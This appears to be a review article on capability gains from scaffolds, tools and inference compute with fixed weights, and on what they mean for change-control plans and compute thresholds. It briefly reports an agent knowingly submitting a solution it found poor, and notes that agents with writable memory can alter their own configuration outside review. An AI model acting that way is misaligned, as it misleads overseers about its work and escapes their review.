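# Capability gains from scaffolding, tool access and inference compute without changes to model weights

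## Models, the systems built around them, and plans that approve changes in advance

A weight-free upgrade makes an AI system more capable without changing the trained model at its center. A developer may give the model a web browser, connect it to a store of documents, place it inside a better program for working through long tasks, or let it reason longer before it answers. These upgrades pose a problem for regulators and AI companies' safety staff because some oversight plans approve certain kinds of change in advance. If such a plan defines a change by what happens to the trained model, a weight-free upgrade does not count as a change.

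### The model and its surroundings

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces further tokens one at a time. It keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that modify themselves, describes the model as a stateless inference engine that needs a persistent structure around it to act with any autonomy.

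Part of that structure is text. The prompt is everything the model receives as input, including standing instructions that the user may never see. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program that sends the prompt, reads the model's output, carries out the actions specified in the output, keeps notes and sometimes starts more copies of the model. Tools are software that the scaffold can operate for the model, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a computer's mouse and keyboard. Tool access means having both the software and permission to use it. In retrieval, the scaffold searches documents for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt, so the model can answer from a manual that was never in its training data. Memory is text kept from one task to the next, such as a file of notes about a customer's software.

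Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A developer can increase it by raising the token budget, which is the maximum amount of text the system may read and write on one task, or by choosing a higher reasoning effort, so that the model produces more intermediate working before its answer. A developer can also run several copies of the model in parallel and have the scaffold compare or merge their answers.

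### One agent loop, step by step

An agent is a model that a scaffold calls repeatedly, passing the result of each action into the next call. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a median function that fails on lists with an even number of entries.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of three tools (open a file, edit a file, run the tests) and the programmer's request.
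2. The model produces a little reasoning and then a line, in an agreed format, that requests a test run. The model itself runs nothing.
3. The scaffold detects the request, runs the tests in a sealed-off environment and appends the result to the prompt: for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the function returned 3, and the right answer is 2.5.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with the whole of the longer text. This time the output asks for the file, and the scaffold pastes its contents in.
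5. On the third call the model outputs an edit that averages two values when the list has even length. The scaffold writes the edit to the file.
6. The fourth call leads to another test run, which fails because the edit averages the wrong pair. The error message goes into the prompt, the fifth call yields a corrected edit, and the test run that follows the sixth call succeeds.
7. The seventh call produces a closing message with no tool request, and the scaffold stops. It would also have stopped, with the bug still there, if the text had reached the token budget first.

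The weights were identical in all seven calls. The faulty edit from the third call would have stood if the model had lacked the test tool, which exposed the error, or if the budget had covered only four calls. Running copies in parallel can also help. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that repairs the function one time in five would produce at least one working repair in five attempts about 67 percent of the time, and the scaffold could use the tests to identify it. Attempts by one model tend to share mistakes, so the true figure would usually be lower.

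### The system as a tuple

Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for everything around them. They then split Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, the last of which covers matters such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints. Their notation has no term for how much computation the system may use. With that term added, and with plainer letters, a system is

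S = (W, p, m, T, g, b)

where W is the weights, p the prompt, m the memory together with any retrieval, T the tools and the permissions that go with them, g the control program, and b the budget: tokens, reasoning effort and number of copies. A configuration is one complete choice of all six. Ren and colleagues use "scaffold" for the four middle entries taken together. A narrower use, in which the scaffold is the control program with the prompts and notes it manages, and tools count separately, suits regulation better, because a regulator may want to allow a new control program and forbid a new tool.

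A weight-free upgrade is then a change from (W, p, m, T, g, b) to (W, p′, m′, T′, g′, b′) that raises the system's capability on some task of interest. The weights W stay the same, and one or more of the other five entries change.

The survey separates the configuration from the execution state, which is the material that builds up during a task and disappears afterwards. The test results in the coding example belong to the execution state. A note that the agent saves for future tasks belongs to m, so it alters the configuration. An agent with a writable memory can therefore change its own configuration while in use, without a developer release that anyone could review.

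The definition excludes techniques that train the model further, including fine-tuning (continued training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning from human ratings or from the agent's own attempts, and training on text that the model has generated. It also excludes replacing the model with its successor. Long reasoning is only partly covered, because training a model to use it well changes W, while letting the finished model reason for longer changes only b. A product release that does both is only partly a weight-free upgrade.

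The distinction between changing the weights and changing the rest of the system is clear enough to apply, but it does not follow any natural boundary in what a system can do. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with skills, which they define as reusable updates that an agent keeps. An agent that has worked out a routine for some job can store it as a tool, an instruction or a memory entry, or, through training, in the weights. The routine may be much the same in each case, but only training changes W. They add that changes to the scaffold are typically faster than training and easier to reverse, yet can still alter behavior substantially. This both helps and hinders oversight, because a developer can remove a browser in an afternoon but can also add one just as quickly.

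### Terms for measuring capability

Every test of an AI model measures it in a particular configuration, including its prompts and tools. Poor instructions or missing tools can make a capable model score poorly, so evaluators try to bring out its full capability, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, build better scaffolds, supply tools and raise the inference compute budget. The same methods improve products without changing the model's weights. Elicitation can also include fine-tuning, which does change the weights, for instance to stop a model from refusing test questions.

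The time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, often 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To estimate it, evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the system on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. The probability of success is commonly modeled as a logistic function of α − β ln *t*, where *t* is the human time. It is 50 percent when that expression equals zero, so the 50 percent horizon is exp(α/β). A 50 percent horizon of two hours means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. Since α and β are estimated from runs of a particular configuration, a new scaffold can change a model's horizon even when its weights stay the same.

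A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. An example might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Thresholds usually describe what "the model" can do without specifying which tools and what budget it should have during testing.

### The predetermined change control plan

The United States already approves some changes to AI medical devices in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a manufacturer to file a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves through repeated retraining could therefore require repeated submissions. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with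 the device, the FDA reviews both, and the manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a further submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first such plans to 2020, before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them in December 2022.

The FDA issued its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on December 4, 2024, and a new version on August 18, 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The current version (FDA, 2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The earlier version (FDA, 2024) sets out these parts in detail.

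The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The agency asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The description also states whether software or a person will implement each change, how often changes will occur, and whether every device will receive the same change or each hospital will receive its own.

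The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change, and sets the criteria for passing in advance. It covers data management, re-training, performance evaluation and the procedure for updating devices and informing users. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol's tests control the risks.

The trade publication MedTech Dive reports one of the agency's examples. Software in an intensive care unit reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under a plan, the manufacturer could retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, then release the update after showing that the device still catches real cases. A version that predicts instability before it begins would need a new submission. A change of users would also need one. For example,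 a plan may let a skin-lesion program for doctors work with additional cameras, but it cannot turn the program into one for patients.

A manufacturer with an approved plan first checks whether the plan specifies the change and whether the work followed the protocol. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the change and goes ahead. If the plan specifies the change but the work departed from the protocol, the manufacturer will likely need to make a new submission. If the plan does not mention the change, the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer has to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that departs from an approved plan risks seizure of its devices or a court injunction.

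The 2024 text mainly addresses retraining. Its leading example of a performance improvement is a model retrained on new data, and retraining has its own place in the protocol. The text also allows some changes around the model, including new input devices, operating systems and cloud infrastructure. Generative AI makes such changes far more numerous. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the sources of change named in the paper: the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, orchestration logic (the control program, in the terms above) and the user interface. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, reports that the agency has in mind tests of the finished product,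 set up as users will receive it, and not of the underlying model alone. After a change, the manufacturer might run the same benchmarks on the device again, possibly under a predetermined plan. The agency also asks how manufacturers should handle updates made by an outside model vendor.

None of that is policy yet. On its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on October 19, 2026.

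### Permitted-change classes

A permitted-change class is a described set of changes that a developer may make without a new approval or a full assessment. An example is "retraining on new data from the same type of sensor, provided sensitivity does not fall". In the notation above, a class is a set of pairs (S, S′), where S is the system before an allowed change and S′ is the system after it. The difficulty arises when the class description mentions only W.

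Suppose a company has approval for a chemistry tutor built on a language model. Its plan permits "minor fine-tuning", defined as further training that uses less than 1 percent of the original run's computation, but doesn't cover tools. Six months later, the company gives the tutor a web browser. Without any further training, the tutor can now look up suppliers, read recent papers and follow a question across dozens of pages.

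What happens next depends on the plan's rule for changes that no class describes, which may be the part its drafters thought about least. If the plan counts only altered weights as a change, the browser needs no review, although a fine-tuning run of 2 percent to correct the spelling of compound names would. If unlisted changes go back to an ordinary safety test, as they do for medical devices, someone has to judge whether the browser matters. European Union law and AI companies' policies have their own definitions of a change to apply. Judging whether the browser matters requires estimating how much a browser, a better scaffold or a larger budget adds to what the same weights can do, and knowing whether the tests behind the original approval gave the model a browser.

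## Estimates that convert upgrades into training compute

A browser might add twelve points to a model's score on chemistry questions, and a new scaffold might halve its failures on a coding test. These results have no common unit, so a regulator cannot easily tell which upgrade is larger, or whether either matters more than a fine-tuning run that would require review under a change plan. Some researchers compare upgrades by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. They mostly calculate this from published scores and estimates of the computation used to train each model, rather than running new experiments.

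### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures upgrades by their compute-equivalent gain. Let P(C) be the benchmark score of a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C, and let P\*(C) be the score of the same model with the upgrade. If a model without the upgrade would need an amount C′ to score just as well, so that P(C′) = P\*(C), then the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

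If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points on a test and an upgrade adds 15, matching the upgrade by training alone would take three doublings, or 2³ = 8 times as much compute. More generally, if a doubling adds *s* points and the upgrade adds Δ, the upgrade is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2^(Δ/*s*).

Because *s* is in the exponent, the estimate depends heavily on how much extra training compute raises scores on the chosen test. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that ten times more compute was associated with about 12 extra points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and about 17 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. A 15-point upgrade would therefore count as an 18-fold compute gain on GPQA Diamond but less than 8-fold on MATH. The estimated gain grows without limit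 as *s* approaches zero, so a very large figure may only mean that extra training does little for that test. If a bare model cannot attempt a task at all, for example because it requires operating a website, no value of C′ exists.

### The 2023 survey

In a survey published in December 2023, Davidson and colleagues sorted upgrades into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing many answers and picking one) and data (better examples for fine-tuning). Their figures are for models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-3.5.

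For each technique, they searched the original paper for a smaller model that, with the enhancement, outscored a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain. For example, Google's PaLM came in versions with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute differed by a factor of about 540/62, or 9. Asking the smaller model to reason step by step (chain of thought) raised its score on grade-school mathematics by more than moving to the larger model did, so the gain was at least about 9. Where a benchmark offered several such pairs, they usually kept the one with the highest gain.

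Most of the techniques gave gains of more than 5 times, and several gave more than 20, while the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Epoch AI's web summary, which has the same title, first gives gains of 5 to 20 times at under 1 percent of the cost, but further down gives 5 to 30 times and one-time costs of up to 10 percent. Individual results fell well outside both ranges. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools, gained more than 20-fold on questions of fact and arithmetic but nothing on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

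Inventors of a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best, which pushes the estimates up. Keeping only the best pair on each benchmark pushes them up further. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged the selective reporting and had little confidence in any single figure, but they thought the collection was informative as a whole.

### The enhancements that left the weights alone

Most of the techniques in the survey changed the weights. All three tool enhancements did, because the models of the time had to learn from examples how to use a browser or a calculator. The table shows the techniques that needed no further training. It also includes one result from the survey's discussion of AlphaCode, a programming system whose score rose further when it drew more candidate programs after the other enhancements were in place.

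| Upgrade | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on two mathematics benchmarks; 1.2 to 2 in a second estimate | Up to 10 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 |
| Tree of thoughts, a search over partial solutions | No estimate possible | About 100 |
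| AlphaCode with 1,000 times as many samples | Over 100 on a coding benchmark | 1,000 |

The second chain-of-thought estimate deserves more weight than the first. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so the first estimate understated the benefit of scaling and overstated the gain from the prompt. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different family of models, probably better trained, and got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the estimate was meaningless because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one. The new tests also contained less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most.

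The scaffold figure rests on a single comparison. LATS explores a tree of possible actions, tests the code it writes and abandons branches that fail. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 prompted with only a few examples. The factor of 10 comes from outside guesses at the training compute of both models, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

On their own, the rows without weight changes suggest that on some tests of mathematics and code, a prompt, an agent program or a much larger sampling budget improved results as much as several times more training compute, and occasionally as much as ten or a hundred times more. These rows include no evidence about adding tools to a fixed model. The phrase "under 1 percent of the cost" doesn't describe them well, because the changes required no one-time compute and instead added expense to every later use. That expense would deter a company serving millions of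 customers much more than a person who wants one answer. Even so, a plan like the chemistry tutor's could review a smaller change but not a larger one if it counts only altered weights.

### Reasoning models

The best-known later estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI models against their training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value near 10. About a tenth of the wider set of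 benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement.

This figure combines the effects of changed weights and longer reasoning. Epoch AI separated them using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 was 3.5 with added reasoning training. Claude 3.7 can run with its long reasoning switched off, and on that assumption about half the gain came from the training and half from the longer reasoning.

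Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, reanalyzed the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* in October 2025. He pointed out that Claude 3.7 wrote about twice as much as its predecessor even with long reasoning off, so that comparison attributed some of the gain from extra inference to training. He instead drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different output lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. On the hardest MATH problems, the gap at equal length was 6 points, while reasoning up to 30 times longer added 28 points. Inference thus accounted for 82 percent of the improvement on those problems, 63 percent on GPQA Diamond and 92 percent on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier.

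Those percentages come from only one pair of models. They also don't show that anyone could have gotten the 28 points from the older weights, since the model learned to use long reasoning productively through the training.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against treating the trend in token use as a measure of inference scaling, since people also spend more hours on bigger jobs. If a newer model uses ten times the tokens to finish a task that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human labor is unchanged, and the improvement comes from something other than extra effort per unit of work. This objection doesn't affect Ord's three percentages, because each benchmark kept the same questions throughout, but it does weaken the case for extending them to AI progress in general.

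### Ord's argument about training-compute thresholds

Ord had already drawn out what longer reasoning could mean for regulation. Some rules single out models by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. In February 2025 Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, that inference could carry a model across such a line while its training compute stayed below it. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more training. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

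effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and then given 10,000 times its usual inference has an effective score of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above both thresholds. *The Inference Gap* calls this problem threshold decoupling. Using 10,000 times the inference across a whole product would be ruinously expensive, but someone with a few important tasks could afford it.

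All of that concerns inference at deployment, where the weights do not change and users pay for the extra computation each time. Ord distinguished it from inference during training, in which a developer runs a model for a long time to produce excellent answers, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the cycle. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. Without search, the final network had an estimated rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185. Inference at deployment therefore added 2,130 points to the skill the network had gained from inference during training.

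Inference during training changes the weights, so a rule that defines a change by its effect on the weights would at least cover it. The computation also counts toward the European threshold. Ord worried about secrecy here, because the Act requires oversight only when a model reaches the market, and a company could take its internal models through many cycles before then.

It is uncertain how much language models can improve this way. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to reproduce a scaffolded system's results without the scaffold. Student models performed worse than the teacher when they were the same size. Larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. If this holds generally, some of what a scaffold adds is hard to train into a model of the same size,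 which would slow the cycle and give scaffolds a lasting advantage.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a revised version, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), in October 2025. It keeps the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performing like one trained with 10²⁷, but its conclusion is milder. Ord wrote in February that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training compute. He changed this to "potentially undermine" in October, and replaced a heading about "breaking" the strategy with one about complicating it. He now writes that thresholds need not be abandoned. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold, and current techniques reach plateaus beyond which more inference adds nothing.

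Both versions suggest a lower threshold for models trained to make use of long inference, though this would make the rule less clear. The GovAI version also suggests basing regulation on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. It adds a misuse risk that the February essay left out. A thief who wants help with a few tasks, such as obtaining a biological weapon, benefits from inference scaling even if running the stolen model at commercial scale would be too expensive.

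### An estimate of the exchange rate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a direct interest in the result because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use.

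Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. In every half-year of releases, extra tokens improved scores by less and less until scores plateaued. Before the plateau, training compute and inference compute could substitute for each other. For example, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while the larger models needed 111,300.

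Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for each order of training saved. The two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The choice matters little for the dispute with Ord, because an order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.71 orders of training under the first figure and about 0.83 under the second, and both are within the range from which Ord took his 0.7. They disagree about the range over which inference can substitute for training at this rate. Ord's example requires four orders of magnitude, but Ruiloba Portilla's curves flatten out.

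The amount of training compute that extra inference can replace varies by benchmark, as a comparison of two open-weight OpenAI models shows. The models were released on the same day, and the larger had about nine times the training compute of the smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more on the harder benchmarks, so extra inference there added to the advantage of training and was a poor substitute for it.

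Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training-compute thresholds remain usable if regulators allow for a jump from inference when setting them. This analysis weakens Ord's argument about deployment, but his argument about training "remains a challenge" because the median cost of running one large set of benchmarks fell about 73-fold a year, making it cheap to generate training data by long reasoning.

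The reassuring half of that conclusion rests on data from single runs, which leave out repeated sampling with a filter, the method behind AlphaCode's hundredfold gain. The data are also sparse, lean toward science and mathematics, and rely on guesses at the training compute of most closed models. The token count at which models reached their best score generally rose from one half-year to the next, so a threshold based on today's plateau would need regular revision.

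### How far the conversion holds

Davidson and colleagues suspected that the gains from separate upgrades don't multiply, but had too little data to check. If they are right, a plan can't simply allow upgrades until the product of their gains reaches some limit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) checked this for improvements in training methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Their experiments involved no scaffolds or tools, but there is good reason to expect the same of upgrades that leave the weights unchanged, because these can overlap. LATS, for example, already makes a model reason in steps and produce several candidates, so multiplying its gain by those of chain of thought and extra sampling would count the same benefit two or three times.

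Gains also change with the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that replacing an older network design with the Transformer, the basis of current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and suggests it arises because developers who keep building larger models will look for methods that suit large models. A gain measured on a small model may therefore poorly predict the gain on a large one, and Davidson and colleagues reported each gain only at the scale of the original experiment.

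Recent results suggest that the older estimates apply poorly to newer models. Toolformer's tools, which included a calculator, were estimated to improve mathematics performance as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, Claude Sonnet 5 used an optional Python interpreter on two thirds of the problems, but its score changed by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score was already close to the maximum, but GPT-5.4 mini's barely changed either. For inference compute, *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests the translation of advanced mathematics into computer-checkable form, reports that at lower reasoning effort GPT-5.6 Sol lost 25.5 points, Gemini 3.7 Flash 12.6, Claude Opus 5 only 2.1 and Claude Fable 5 none. These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because the first two were lowered to "medium" and the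 Claude models only to "high", and companies define these settings differently. The results still make a universal conversion rate such as 0.7 hard to defend.

These estimates could be too high or too low for current models. These models often reason step by step without being prompted to, so older prompting techniques add less. But they can also operate tools that earlier models had to be fine-tuned to use, and Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefit more from enhancements. They recommended testing one family of models with and without each upgrade, on benchmarks chosen in advance. For agent tasks that a model cannot attempt without a scaffold, they proposed comparing one scaffold with another.

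## Experiments that change the scaffold or the tools and keep the model fixed

Evaluators have since tested many scaffolds using the with-and-without comparison that Davidson and colleagues recommended. They keep the weights fixed, replace the control program (usually along with its prompts and tools), and run both configurations on the same tasks, so they don't have to guess at training compute. The results still range from no detectable difference to nearly double the score, sometimes for the same model.

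### METR's 2024 experiment

METR, an independent organization that tests AI agents, ran an early experiment of this kind in March 2024. It wanted to estimate how much more dangerous a model could become after a safety test if its developer, or someone who had stolen the weights, kept working on it. METR used 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, science questions and rough numerical estimates. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task because success rates had leveled off by that point.

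METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The basic one extracted commands from the model's text and could run only Bash (a command line) and Python. The "chat" version used OpenAI's message format and its standard syntax for calling tools. The "all tools" version added file editing, web browsing, image viewing and structured reasoning. The most complex version had the model propose eight actions at each step and carried out the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings.

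Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's own training. The raw GPT-4 model completed 5 percent of the tasks in the basic scaffold, and the June 2023 release completed 30 percent. METR's scaffold work then raised that release's score to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant, since each figure was uncertain by about 6 points. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the gain from OpenAI's training is probably somewhat overstated. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold can also lower a score.

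The upgrade behind the 38 percent figure also added trained weights. The weights that produced the actions stayed the same, but the reward model was a copy of that model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. A change plan would have to cover every trained component, not only the approved model's weights, to include this addition. The reward model also had to read all of the text, which roughly doubled the tokens used for the same number of steps. The 8 points therefore combine the effects of better prompts and tools, a newly trained component and extra inference.

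### METR's 2026 comparison with commercial products

By 2026 the large developers were selling scaffolds, and METR compared two of them, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with ReAct and Triframe, the scaffolds it uses for its time horizon estimates. METR's version of ReAct is a plain agent loop. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions in parallel, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list, and each developer has optimized its product for its own models.

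METR compared time horizons by drawing many bootstrap samples (random resamples of its results) and recalculating both horizons in each. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex had a longer time horizon than Triframe in 14.5 percent. The GPT-5 result leans toward Triframe, METR's scaffold, but neither difference is statistically significant.

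The products might have needed more tokens. In every scaffold, METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. METR's plot of success against tokens used had not clearly flattened for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed.

Many readers had doubted that METR's general-purpose scaffolds could match products that companies had put so much effort into. Critics repeated the objection in April 2026. They argued that much of the practical progress of 2025 had come from Claude Code and Codex, so METR's chart understated the best available systems. They also wrote that METR had never tested those products, but corrected this after a reader pointed out METR's comparison. METR had also run smaller checks earlier, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and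 had seen no major improvement in any of them.

METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, checking and correcting the work, whereas its tasks allow no human input. Some transcripts fit this explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was present to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

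This answers the objection only for fairly large effects in autonomous work on METR's tasks. METR acknowledged that it had adapted the two products only roughly and that prompting them not to give up early might help moderately. It also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model adapted to Codex, might do better in Codex, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double. A doubling would still be a large gain, but it would come partly from different weights. METR also compared each product with the scaffold that had done better with its model in preliminary tests, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, which made the comparison harder for the products.

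Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores on this test, in which agents fix real bugs in open-source Python projects, rose significantly when the group upgraded its scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to measure the frontier of capability.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

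Agents make many choices at random, so the same configuration solves somewhat different tasks each time it runs. Most comparisons ran each scaffold only once, which makes it hard to tell a real difference from this variation. Liu and Han (2026) addressed this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by rerunning unchanged configurations. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

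On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model and scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of the tasks, from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Changing the scaffold also changed 13 percent, and changing the model changed 26 percent. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points averaged over four models, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The two scaffolds are very different programs. Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

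Liu and Han also show that a single run can mislead. The first time they ran the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. This gap was statistically significant, and anyone who had done only that run would have attributed it to the scaffold. With 45 tasks, a test would miss even a real difference of 13 points about half the time.

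Some pairs of model and scaffold showed larger effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set, probably because some of its responses ran into a length limit, and Claude Code asked the model to continue while OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

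In smaller experiments too, changing the scaffold affected token use more reliably than success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Ben Sghaier (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of one scaffold with the same model. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without a matching gain in quality. This comparison is the closest to the ordinary updates that a change plan would have to cover.

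In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 workplace tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and a report that depends on it, and found wider gaps. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. These gaps are probably somewhat inflated, because each combination was run only once and the best of seven scores will exceed the worst by chance even if the scaffolds are equally good. Chance cannot explain the gap for the tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source scaffold. OpenCode was this model's best scaffold here but its worst in Liu and Han's tests, so how well a scaffold suits a model on one kind of work is a poor guide to how well it will suit that model on another.

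### Whether the scaffold matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often affects results more than the choice among comparable frontier models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard scaffold. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9 to 55.4 percent.

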